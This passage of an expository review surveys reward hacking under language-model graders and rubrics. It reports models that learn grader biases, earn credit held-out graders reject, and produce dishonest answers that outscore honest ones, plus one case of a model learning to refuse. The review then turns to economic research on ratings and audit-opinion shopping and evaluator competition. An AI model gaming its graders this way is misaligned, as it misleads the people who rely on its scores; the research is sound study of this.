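Even the more varied panels did not stop reward hacking. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats. Every grader on the panel rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried using the panel's lowest score, which worked worse overall than the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

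The difference in data may explain much of the contrast. Randomly reversed comparisons contain no consistent bias for five reward models to learn. But if human raters tend to prefer longer answers, all five will learn to score them higher, and taking the minimum of the five scores will not correct the bias.

### Training against rubrics

More recent experiments that use rubrics and language models as graders show the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training. Every 20 steps, the researchers also scored answers to a separate set of questions with both GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much and was not used in training.

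On medical questions, the score Claude gave the largest model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On scientific questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Claude is also an imperfect measure of quality, but a grader that was always equally harsh would lower the whole curve without making it turn downwards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors could change as the answers change.

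They then removed a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no criterion counted every time. This resembles picking an evaluator at random. Late in training, Claude's scores were up to 3 points higher on medical questions and 7 points higher on scientific ones than without the change. The change slowed the decline in scores, but the largest model's scientific score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak.

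*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar split in a run where the trained model and its grader each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, that grader's rating of the answers rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while a separate reference grader's rating fell from 803 to 502. The researchers do not claim that people's ratings would have fallen in the same way.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the graders' errors more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with stronger models much more closely than GPT-4o-mini did. They kept three of those stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, out of training. At each check, they took the criteria that the training grader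 had newly credited and counted how many all three held-out graders rejected.

| Training grader | Rejected credits, medical | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, most of the credit the model was newly earning was therefore for output that all three held-out graders marked wrong. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase on medical questions. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

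The two training graders made similar kinds of mistakes, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Both often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it was required to state, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. A panel containing both would probably remove many of the errors that only GPT-4o-mini made, but not the ones that both made.

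Natural graders have many overlapping biases, so it is hard to know which ones a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a grader, such as a bonus for self-praise. They tested four biases on two sets of questions, and reward hacking appeared in six of the eight cases, starting between training steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the rewarded habit already tended to occur in good answers.

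Training with the bonus for self-praise reduced the model's score on HealthBench, a test that uses medical rubrics written by physicians, from 42.8 to 36.1. Training without any added bias raised the score to 47.4. The setup is artificial and the model had only 4 billion parameters, but the researchers knew exactly which error the training had exploited.

### When every grader uses the same rubric

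A grader that applies a rubric perfectly can still reward a bad answer if the rubric is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model they had trained against GPT-OSS-120B with answers from the original model. Three held-out graders chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual accuracy by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

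The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not vary the weights, so they cannot confirm that the imbalance caused this. Still, graders using the same rubric share its errors, and adding more graders would not remove them.

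*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, when the supplied evidence contains no such figure. A language model wrote a rubric that awarded full marks for the answer "0.0%" on the criterion about preventing infection, because there were no trials. A grader using the rubric gave 100 to an answer of 0.0% and 36 to an honest answer explaining that no figure could be calculated.

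Qin and colleagues collected 150 questions that the available evidence could not settle and had eleven language models write rubrics for them. Another model, which could read the rubrics, tried to write dishonest answers that scored at least as well as an honest one. It succeeded on 8% to 26% of questions, depending on which model had written the rubric. These figures also depend on how the answers are checked for dishonesty. On a harder set of 45 questions, three checking setups gave success rates of 33%, 76% and 67% for the same answers and scores. The experiment tests rubrics against a deliberate attacker and does not show how often ordinary training would find the same weaknesses.

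Shared errors can also make a model too cautious. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model trained by several graders with a shared doubt learned to refuse, and using a jury of graders did not prevent this.

### Whether using disagreement helps

In 2026, Afrin and Shihab compared the three rules on real answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test questions from a set of school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. The mean selected a correct answer for 12 questions. The minimum and the penalised mean each selected one for 13, a difference that chance could easily produce. The best single grader, which they had identified using separate questions, selected one for 9.

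Using all five graders instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The panel also overrated the selected answers less than a single grader did. The test is small, and the model that wrote the answers succeeded in only about 3% of attempts, so the test provides little evidence about stronger models.

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training on answers that graders disagree about. If two graders' ratings of an answer differ too much, the method replaces the answer's reward with the average for its group of answers. The answer then has no direct effect on training, whereas a penalty would teach the model to avoid such answers. The paper also tests giving more weight to a grader with higher confidence, meaning one that assigned most of the probability to a single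 rating.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. One pair of graders was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the other was DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. A dash means they report no result for that combination.

| Reward during training | Gemini and DeepSeek | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Worse grader alone | 0.296 | 0.338 |
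| Better grader alone | 0.338 | 0.339 |
| Plain average | 0.307 | – |
| Plain average, ignoring disputed answers | 0.347 | 0.295 |
| Weighted by confidence | – | 0.330 |
| Weighted by confidence, ignoring disputed answers | – | 0.364 |

The plain average did worse than the better grader alone. This is compatible with Afrin and Shihab's result, because a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one. Ignoring disputed answers helped the pair with Gemini, but with the other pair it led to a lower score than using either grader alone, unless Liu and colleagues also weighted the graders by confidence.

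The gains also depended on how a dispute was defined. On a sample of 1,000 questions, the Gemini pair scored 0.314 when training used every answer. Ignoring the 5% of answers with the widest gaps in ratings raised this to 0.330, but ignoring only 2% lowered it to 0.273 and ignoring 9% lowered it to 0.301. This irregular pattern may partly reflect chance differences between training runs. On a set of difficult science questions, where Liu and colleagues repeated the training five times, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single grader scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant.

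GPT-4o-mini was one of the training graders and also graded the HealthBench results, but the best combination still came first when Liu and colleagues rescored the answers with another company's model. They also warn that if one grader correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses, the method removes the disputed answer from training, and the model does not learn to avoid the problem.

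## How agents choose among evaluators

Developers choose which graders score a language model's answers, but a company that needs an audit or a credit rating usually chooses and pays its own evaluator. Evaluators may loosen their standards to win this business, but shopping for a favorable evaluator can change results even if every evaluator is honest and keeps its standards fixed.

### The best of several honest ratings

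Suppose several agencies rate a bond, and each rating equals the bond's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Any single rating is right on average, but if the issuer collects two and shows investors only the higher one, that rating exceeds the average of the two by half the gap between them. The gap averages 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so the rating investors see is on average about 0.56σ too high.

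The inflation grows with the number of ratings. It shrinks if the agencies tend to make the same mistakes, because an issuer gains only from the part of the errors that differs between agencies. If the correlation between any two agencies' errors is ρ, that part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), and the inflation is proportional to this standard deviation. The table gives the inflation in units of σ.

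| Ratings collected | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |

When graders' errors are correlated, averaging their scores is less useful, but an agent also gains less by shopping for the most favorable grader. If all the graders made exactly the same errors, the agent would have no reason to shop around.

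The ESG ratings that Berg and colleagues compared had an average correlation of 0.54. If two such ratings are on the same scale and roughly normally distributed, a firm that quotes only the higher one appears about 0.38 standard deviations better than the average of the two. For credit ratings, whose correlation is about 0.99, the difference is 0.06.

### Why complex assets encourage shopping

Bond issuers have paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, but until the years before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies upgraded bonds more often than they downgraded them. Skreta and Veldkamp, summarising research they published in 2009, argue that issuers started shopping for ratings so much later because assets became more complex. Agencies mostly agree about a simple bond, but even honest ones can reach quite different conclusions about a security built from thousands of mortgages.

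An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose each rating costs an issuer 10, each extra point on the rating adds 20 to the sale price, and the issuer decides in advance how many ratings to buy. For a simple asset, σ is 0.5 points. A second rating would raise the best score by 0.28 points on average, adding only 5.6 to the expected price, so the issuer buys one rating and there is no inflation. For a complex asset, σ is 2 points. A second rating adds 22.6 to the expected price and a third adds 11.3, but a fourth would add only 7.3. The issuer buys three ratings and shows the best, which is on average 1.7 points too high, even though the agencies are as honest as before and charge the same fees.

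### Investors who know about the shopping

Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) point out in *Fear of Rejection?* that the buyers in Skreta and Veldkamp's model naively take the ratings they see at face value. An investor who knew that every issuer showed the best of three independent ratings could subtract 0.85σ from it and be right on average, where σ is the standard deviation of a single rating's error. The corrected rating would be more accurate than a single unselected rating, because the highest of three errors varies less than one error does (its standard deviation is about 0.75σ). If the investor could see all three ratings, their average would be more accurate still, with a standard deviation of 0.58σ.

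But issuers keep shopping for ratings despite this correction. If investors subtract 1.7 points from every rating of a complex asset, an issuer that bought only one rating would save 20 in fees and lose 34 on the price. All issuers therefore pay for three ratings, even though this doesn't fool investors.

Investors do worse when they don't know which issuers have shopped. Suppose half the issuers show their only rating and the other half show the best of three. The average inflation is 0.42σ. An investor who subtracts that amount from every rating undervalues the first group's bonds by 0.42σ and overvalues the second group's by the same amount. The investor could do slightly better by discounting very high ratings more, since they are more likely to come from shoppers, but still could not separate the two groups. The right discount also depends on σ and ρ, which are presumably hardest to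 estimate for the complex assets that encourage shopping.

### Why a weak offering needs a strict certifier

So far, a verdict has been worth the same whoever gave it. The factory's approval was worth 100 even if it came from the lenient inspector, so a factory that could choose would always choose that one. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, study owners who need a verdict that other people will believe. Their main example is a company that wants its technology to become an industry standard. The model has three stages:

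1. The owner chooses a certifier. Some certifiers sympathise with owners, while others care mainly about users.
2. The certifier studies the technology and decides whether to endorse it. It may also demand concessions, such as a lower price.
3. Users see the verdict and adopt the technology if they expect to benefit.

A stricter certifier is less likely to endorse the technology, but its endorsement is more persuasive.

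The simplest version appears in Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. Users who adopt the technology gain a + b + c. Everyone knows a, the technology's apparent strength. Only the certifier learns b, its hidden quality. The concession c is worth something to users but reduces the owner's profit, π(c). The certifier gives the owner's profit a weight of α compared with users' benefit, so it endorses the technology if

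a + b + c + απ(c) ≥ 0.

Users cannot see b, but they know α and can work out what an endorsement implies. They adopt the technology if

a + c + (average b among technologies the certifier would endorse) ≥ 0.

Suppose b is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the owner earns 10 if users adopt, and there are no concessions yet. An attractive technology has a = −2 and a weak one has a = −6. Users would adopt neither without a certificate, because the average b is zero.

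| Certifier's weight on the owner's profit | Attractive: chance of endorsement | Attractive: users' average gain if endorsed | Weak: chance of endorsement | Weak: users' average gain if endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4 | 20% | 2 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 2 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0 | 60% | −2 |

Each technology's owner picks the most sympathetic certifier that users will still believe. The attractive technology's owner goes to the certifier with a weight of 0.8. The weak technology would also have its best chance of endorsement there, but users would ignore the endorsement because they would lose 2 on average by trusting it. Its owner therefore does best with the stricter certifier, which has a weight of 0.4.

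Owners can also persuade users by making concessions. Suppose either owner can give users a free licence that is worth 1 to them and reduces its own profit from 10 to 8.5. The weak technology's owner can then use a certifier with a weight of about 0.59 and win endorsement half the time, which raises its expected profit from 4 to 4.25. For the attractive technology, the licence would raise the chance of endorsement from 80% to 90% but reduce expected profit from 8 to 7.65, so its owner makes no concession. In general, owners of weaker technologies make larger concessions and choose more credible certifiers.

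This result depends on users knowing how sympathetic each certifier is. If they mistook the certifier at 0.8 for the one at 0.4, the weak technology's owner would choose the certifier at 0.8, and users would adopt a technology that on average made them worse off.

### A test on standard-setting bodies

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 standard-setting bodies, mostly in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. They coded how strongly each body favoured technology owners or users and what its rules required of owners, such as licensing patents without royalties. They found that bodies favouring owners required weaker concessions from them, even after accounting for differences between industries. Such bodies were also more common in mature fields, which Chiao and colleagues treat as a sign of attractive technologies.

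The first finding has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve shopping, since a body run for users will naturally ask more of owners. Chiao and colleagues argue that this may not hold when there are few bodies to choose from. A body that leans towards owners may then have to demand large concessions so that users will trust the weak technologies it endorses, while a body that leans towards users may ask for little in order to attract owners of strong technologies. They divided the sample by the number of rival bodies in the same field and found that the link between leaning towards users and demanding concessions was considerably stronger where there were many rivals. That supports the shopping model, since the simpler explanation would apply equally in both groups.

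The evidence is indirect because the data describe the bodies' rules, not how individual owners chose among them. Chiao and colleagues found the bodies through lists and referrals, and could include only those that still existed.

### Hidden rejections

In Lerner and Tirole's model the owner applies only once, but many applicants apply several times and mention only the application that succeeded. Academic journals, for example, do not publish lists of the papers they reject, so an author can try the most prestigious journal first and then try less prestigious ones.

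Farhi and colleagues model sellers who don't know the quality of their own products. A top certifier passes only high-quality products, and a second-tier certifier also passes low-quality products but rejects those that nobody should buy. Neither makes mistakes, so sellers have no reason to try a second certifier of the same kind. They can go straight to the second tier, or they can try the top certifier first and turn to the second tier if rejected, which delays the sale.

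Suppose that, leaving aside the unsaleable products, 30% are of high quality and worth 100 to buyers, and the rest are worth 40. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and a delayed sale is worth 10% less to the seller. If every seller plays safe, a second-tier certificate reveals nothing about whether quality is high or low, and each product sells for 58. A seller who tries the top certifier first, while everyone else plays safe, expects

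0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 58 = 66.5.

A seller who tries the top tier first gets 100 if its product passes, and if the product fails, buyers can't tell it from the products of sellers who never tried. Every seller therefore has a reason to try the top tier first. But once they all do, buyers know that any product with a second-tier certificate has failed at the top tier, and they pay only 40 for it. Sellers then expect 30 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 40 = 55.2, which is less than the 58 each would get if they all went straight to the second tier. No seller can gain by switching back alone, because one who went straight to the second tier would now get 40.

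One seller's ambition makes the others more ambitious, because it adds to the stigma of the second tier. When sellers are impatient, this can make either pattern self-sustaining, with all of them playing safe or all being ambitious. If a delayed sale is worth only half as much, a seller gets more by playing safe when the others do (58 against 50.3) and by being ambitious when the others are (44 against 40). Farhi and colleagues assume that sellers then settle on the pattern that is better for them, which here is playing safe. Their example is a junior academic nearing a tenure decision who sends a promising paper to *Management Science* rather than the *American Economic Review*, partly because the review is faster.

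Buyers can also learn of rejections by accident. In the example with the 10% delay cost, sellers play safe if buyers hear about more than roughly 75% of rejections. If buyers heard about all of them, sellers would be better off, but buyers would have less information because no seller would try the top certifier and buyers couldn't tell high quality from low.

Top certifiers also gain from hiding rejections. In the example, a top certifier with no direct competitor could charge sellers up to 8.5 (66.5 − 58) if it hid its rejections. If it published them, no seller would apply at any price. Farhi and colleagues mention that in 2009 the College Board, which runs the SAT university entrance test, began letting students report only some of their scores. The competing ACT already allowed this, and critics asked whether the board was worried about losing market share.

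### Bond issuers and their raters

Credit-rating agencies have given issuers several ways to avoid an unwelcome rating. According to Farhi and colleagues, who cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, an issuer that lost an appeal against a proposed rating could still keep it unpublished by paying the agency a "break-up fee" for its work. Their earlier draft, *Fear of Rejection?* (2008), also quotes congressional testimony by the law professor John Coffee about consulting services. An agency would charge one fee to explain its model and indicate the likely rating, and a second to issue that rating if the client still wanted it.

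These practices show that issuers could shop for favorable ratings, but not how much they did. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that agencies were more likely to have downgraded structured securities by January 2008 if only one agency had rated them, and that these downgrades were more severe. One would expect this if some issuers had dropped the agencies with lower opinions. But an issuer might also buy a single rating to save money, and the unpublished opinions that would distinguish the two explanations are not available.

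### Companies that change auditors

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on them. Managers usually most want to avoid a *going-concern* warning, a statement of serious doubt that the company can stay in business. Companies that change auditors after a warning often receive another from the new auditor, so shopping for a better opinion may seem not to work.

The accounting researcher Clive Lennox argued in 2000 that this is the wrong comparison. Suppose a struggling company has an 80% chance of a warning from its present auditor and a 60% chance from another. If it switches, it will probably still receive a warning, but switching reduces the risk by a quarter. Lennox therefore estimated which opinions the British companies in his data would have received if those that switched had stayed and those that stayed had switched. He found that the opinions would have been less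 favourable.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied this method to American companies from 1996 to 1998. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. These dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than others, perhaps because managers waited until they could tell what the auditor would write. A commentary on the research, *Opinion Shopping and the Role of Audit Committees*, gives the sample as 19,273 company-years and concludes that management manipulation "reigns supreme". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Lennox's estimate, which implies that about five in six dismissals had some other motive.

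Other researchers have used Lennox's method to look for less visible kinds of switching, such as when a company keeps its audit firm but changes the person who signs the opinion. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, found evidence of this in China, where companies must disclose which partner led the audit. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* reports that companies also shop successfully for clean opinions on their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. This happened mainly where audit firms faced strong competition.

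These studies rely on statistical estimates of audit opinions that were never given. If managers and auditors know something about a company that is missing from the researchers' data, the estimates may be wrong, and an ordinary change of auditor may look like opinion shopping.

#### Whether the missing warnings were deserved

A company can have a good reason to prefer an auditor that issues fewer warnings. Its managers may know that the company is sound but be unable to convince their current auditor, who may be too quick to warn. Switching auditors would then replace a false warning with a correct opinion.

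*Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) supports this explanation for some companies. Using American data from 2000 to 2017, it finds that clients avoided going-concern warnings by moving between offices of the same audit firm. But successful shopping was more common among companies at low risk of bankruptcy. The shoppers tended to choose offices that issued few false alarms, and those that succeeded later reported higher-quality earnings than those that failed. In *Bankrupcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure* (1998), an earlier study of British companies, Lennox also concluded that switching does not necessarily harm investors. He warned that forcing companies to change auditors periodically could make audit reports less accurate.

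Other results are less reassuring. CFO, a trade publication, describes research that included 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy. Of these, 45% of the opinion shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the rest. The method may partly create this gap if it classes companies as shoppers because they chose the auditor less likely to warn. The warnings would still have been useful, since these companies did fail. The American Accounting Association also reports research in which shoppers had more misstatements in their accounts. That research counted companies as shoppers whether they left a strict auditor or stayed with a lenient one.

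The studies with reassuring results and those with worrying results measure different mistakes. An auditor that warns less often raises fewer false alarms about companies that survive but misses more companies that fail. Data on bankrupt companies show only the second effect. To judge whether shopping makes opinions less accurate overall, a researcher would have to count both kinds of mistake across the same set of companies and decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed failure.

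Managers may also want an auditor who will accept different figures. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* found that after switching auditors, companies more often changed their accounting estimates in ways that raised profits, and by larger amounts. A company might, for example, estimate that its machines will last longer. This pattern is harder to explain as a search for a more accurate opinion, although a new management team could have its own reasons for changing both the auditor and the estimates.

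### Banks that change charters

An American bank can change its supervisors by switching between a national and a state charter. Agarwal and colleagues found that state and federal supervisors can differ in strictness. A bank may therefore be able to improve its rating by switching charters, without improving its finances.

The economist Marcelo Rezende found that banks' ratings tended to improve after they switched charters, which suggests that this happens. But ratings alone can't show why a bank switched. It may have been about to strengthen its finances anyway, or it may have wanted a supervisor with more experience of the business it planned to enter. The economist Richard Rosen studied banks that changed federal regulators and considered the freedom to choose broadly beneficial.

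A bank may also prefer a strict regulator, for the same reason that the owner of a weak technology prefers a strict certifier. Farhi and colleagues describe a model by Morrison and White in which banks apply to regulators of differing ability, and a bank that satisfies a strict regulator can attract more deposits. This happens only if depositors notice which regulator approved the bank and would lose money if it failed. When deposit insurance covers their savings, they have little reason to check, so a strict regulator's approval is less useful to the bank.

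## When competition lowers evaluators' standards, and when it raises them

An evaluator that loses applicants to a more lenient rival can accept the loss or loosen its own standard. Loosening a standard to win or keep the agents it judges is *catering*. Catering makes verdicts more lenient for everyone who comes to that evaluator, while shopping among fixed standards does so only for the agents who shop.

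### The race to the lowest threshold

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes a simple model of competition between two firms. Each firm sets a threshold score and accepts everyone who reaches it. It gains a fixed amount from each good applicant it accepts and loses the same amount from each bad one. Applicants can pay to raise their scores, but this doesn't make them better. They go to the firm with the lower threshold, or pick one at random if the thresholds are equal.

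Suppose 80 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 80, and each score is the applicant's percentage chance of being good. An applicant gains 20 from passing and loses 1 for each point added by gaming the score, so everyone up to 20 points below the threshold does so and passes. The firm gains 1 from each good applicant it passes and loses 1 from each bad one.

| Threshold | Applicants who pass | Share of them who are good | Profit for a single firm | Profit for each of two firms |
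|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 65% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 60% | 8 | 4 |
| 50 | 50 | 55% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 70 | 45% | −7 | −3.5 |

A firm with no competitor chooses 70, which lets in everyone who is more likely to be good than bad. Two firms at 70 would earn 4.5 each. But if one of them moved to 69, it would attract every applicant and earn almost 9. The other firm then has the same reason to go lower. They keep undercutting each other until both reach 40, where half of those who pass are bad and neither firm earns anything. Hardt and colleagues prove that this break-even threshold is the only one at which both firms can settle.

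At that point, neither firm can influence how applicants behave. If one raised its threshold, its applicants would go to the other firm and behave as before. If one lowered its threshold, it would lose money. Hardt and colleagues call a firm's ability to change people's behaviour by changing its rule *performative power*, and in this model competition reduces it to zero.

The race stops at 40 because each firm bears the losses from its own mistakes. An evaluator that earned a fee for every pass and lost nothing from bad ones would keep lowering its threshold until it passed everyone. The result also assumes that applicants know both thresholds, can switch freely and value a pass from either firm equally. It further assumes that each firm has room for every applicant, chooses only a threshold and has no reputation to protect. Changing these assumptions can slow the race, stop it or reverse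 it.

### Harder tests when places are limited

An evaluator can often choose the test as well as the pass mark. In *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission*, Hancart (2026) models two firms that each choose how accurate and how difficult to make a pass-or-fail test, and how likely they are to accept a candidate with each result. Candidates know how good they are, see what both firms offer and apply to one. Difficult tests are good at identifying the best candidates, since few others pass, and easy tests are good at identifying the worst, since few others fail.

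Suppose the firms have room for everyone, but the average candidate is not worth accepting. Competition then leads both firms to make their tests as easy as they can while still learning something useful, but they still use the most accurate test available. They learn a lot about the weakest candidates and little about the others, and they earn no more than they would without a test.

Neither firm gains by switching to a harder test, because the switch would appeal most to weak candidates. To attract anyone to a harder test, a firm must be more generous in some other way, such as accepting some of the people who fail, and weak candidates are the most likely to fail.

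In this model, better applicants also lead to easier tests. The firms lower the difficulty until the average person who passes is worth nothing to them, and a stronger pool lets them lower it further. Hancart suggests this as one possible reason American colleges have become less selective on average.

Limiting the number of places can reverse the result. In an invented example, 30 of 100 candidates are strong and worth 10 each to a firm, and the other 70 are weak and cost it 10 each.

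| Test | Strong candidates who pass | Weak candidates who pass | Average value of a candidate who passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 40% | 0.1 |
| Hard | 60% | 5% | 6.7 |

When each firm has only five places, the firms can fill them all with candidates who pass even the hard test, since more than 20 do. Attracting more applicants then doesn't help, and each firm cares only about the quality of the five it accepts. The hard test also appeals more to strong candidates, because fewer weak candidates pass it by luck and compete with them for places. Hancart shows that in such cases it is an equilibrium for both firms to use the hardest available test. The same happens if firms have room for everyone but can compete on wages, and they then pay too much instead of accepting too many people.

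A regulator can also be safe from undercutting because its market is too large for firms to leave. In the California effect, for example, firms stay even though regulators elsewhere are laxer.

### Certifiers who sell to applicants

Employers often rely on tests that somebody else sells. *Employer Competition and Certification* (Chopra) models a single certifier that sells tests to a job applicant who has some idea of their own ability. There are two employers, and everyone would rather work for the top one. Each employer announces a hiring standard, which is the lowest expected ability it will accept.

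The certifier wants to charge confident applicants more but cannot tell who is confident. If it offers others a cheaper test, confident applicants may buy that one instead. The certifier can reduce this problem by selling less informative tests, on which people of high and low ability get more similar results. These tests are more likely to satisfy the less selective employer than the top one, so the top employer gets fewer applicants.

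The top employer may respond by lowering its standard. Chopra finds cases in which it would hire only people who are certain to have high ability if the certifier could see how confident applicants were. In these cases, the employer never requires certainty when the certifier can't see applicants' confidence, even if the other employer is so unattractive that it would otherwise have no effect on the top employer's choice. The top employer therefore lowers its standard partly because of how the certifier makes its money. Adding a competing employer would have less effect if the tests were more informative.

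### When other people rely on the verdict

A firm that hires a bad applicant bears the loss itself. A rating agency, by contrast, sells its rating to a bond issuer, and investors lose money if the rating is wrong. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) study when such an agency will tell the truth.

In their model, a bond is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad bonds default. The agency receives an imperfect signal about the bond and proposes a rating. The issuer then decides whether to pay the fee and publish it. No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so an agency with a bad signal can either report it and earn nothing, or give a good rating and collect the fee. If the bond later defaults, investors find out that the agency lied and ignore its ratings from then on. The agency therefore inflates the rating if

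fee > e × p × ρ,

where e is the probability that its signal is correct, p is the probability that a bad bond defaults, and ρ is the value of the future business it would lose.

Suppose the fee is 4, the signal is correct 90% of the time and the agency's future business is worth 50. If 20% of bad bonds default, a false rating costs the agency 0.9 × 0.2 × 50 = 9 on average, more than the fee, so it tells the truth. In a boom, when perhaps only 5% default, the expected cost falls to 2.25, below the fee, and the agency inflates the rating.

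The fee depends on who buys the bonds. Some investors are *trusting* and take ratings at face value. Others understand the agency's incentives and ignore a good rating that the agency would have given anyway. When more investors are trusting, a false rating is worth more to the issuer, so the agency can charge more for it. Bolton and colleagues argue that ratings are least reliable in booms, because more investors are trusting and there are fewer defaults. They cite research that found that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the American housing boom.

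An agency also has more to gain by pleasing an issuer that brings it a lot of business. Bolton and colleagues cite US Securities and Exchange Commission figures on a sample of subprime mortgage securities, in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. An agency that offended one or two of them could have lost a large part of its income.

#### Adding a second agency

In this model, adding a second agency has two opposing effects on honesty. A second good rating adds less to a bond's price than the first, so each of two agencies earns a smaller fee for a false rating than a single agency would, which weakens the incentive to inflate. But each also has less future business to lose, which strengthens that incentive. In a version with two periods, where the future business consists of the next period's fees, these effects cancel out, and two agencies inflate under exactly the same conditions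 as one.

Competition still does harm, because an issuer with two proposed ratings can choose to publish just the better one. Bolton and colleagues find that when enough investors are trusting, two honest agencies produce less total benefit than one honest agency, though they do better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. The harm from competition in this model therefore comes from issuers shopping for ratings, not from agencies catering to issuers.

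This conclusion depends on how Bolton and colleagues model reputation. In the two-period version of their model, an agency caught lying loses the next period's fees, whether or not it has a competitor. But they acknowledge that investors can more easily abandon a dishonest agency when another is available, which could make competing agencies more careful than a monopolist.

### When more evaluators reveal more

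Issuers can shop for ratings because they can hide the ones they dislike. If nobody can hide a result, competition can have the opposite effect. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) studies several *senders* who each want to influence the same decision-maker. Each sender can choose any test, free of charge, and the decision-maker sees all the results. A sender can add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it, so an outcome is stable only if no sender would gain by revealing more.

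For example, suppose 30 of 100 bonds are good, and investors buy a bond only if it has at least an even chance of being good. A rater who wants to maximise sales can design a test that passes all 30 good bonds and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of the bonds that pass are good, so investors buy all 60.

In this example, a second rater helps only if it wants something different from the first. If it also wants to maximise sales, it has no reason to reveal anything more, and investors still buy 60 bonds. If it works for a competitor who wants sales to fall, it can test the 60 bonds that passed and expose the 30 bad ones, so investors buy only the 30 good ones.

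Gentzkow and Kamenica show that preventing senders from colluding, adding more senders, or making their interests less aligned never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative. But two outcomes can reveal different things, so that neither is more informative than the other, and senders who fail to coordinate can then leave the decision-maker worse off than before. They state the general result more cautiously in the abstract of the version published in 2017, where they find that the effect of competition is ambiguous without a condition on which tests each sender can use.

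Senders may also compete by revealing information about themselves. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each of several senders wants a customer to choose its proposal and decides how much to disclose about its quality. Each sender discloses more when there are more senders, because a mediocre proposal that looks fairly good may beat one rival but will rarely beat many. Disclosure becomes complete as the number of senders grows without limit.

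### Vehicle emissions tests

Competition between garages that test vehicle emissions is similar to the race between two thresholds. Drivers choose and pay the garage, and almost all of them want to pass. But a dirty car mostly harms other people, so the garage does not bear the losses that ended the race at 40.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Where rules restricted test prices, new facilities used leniency to establish themselves.

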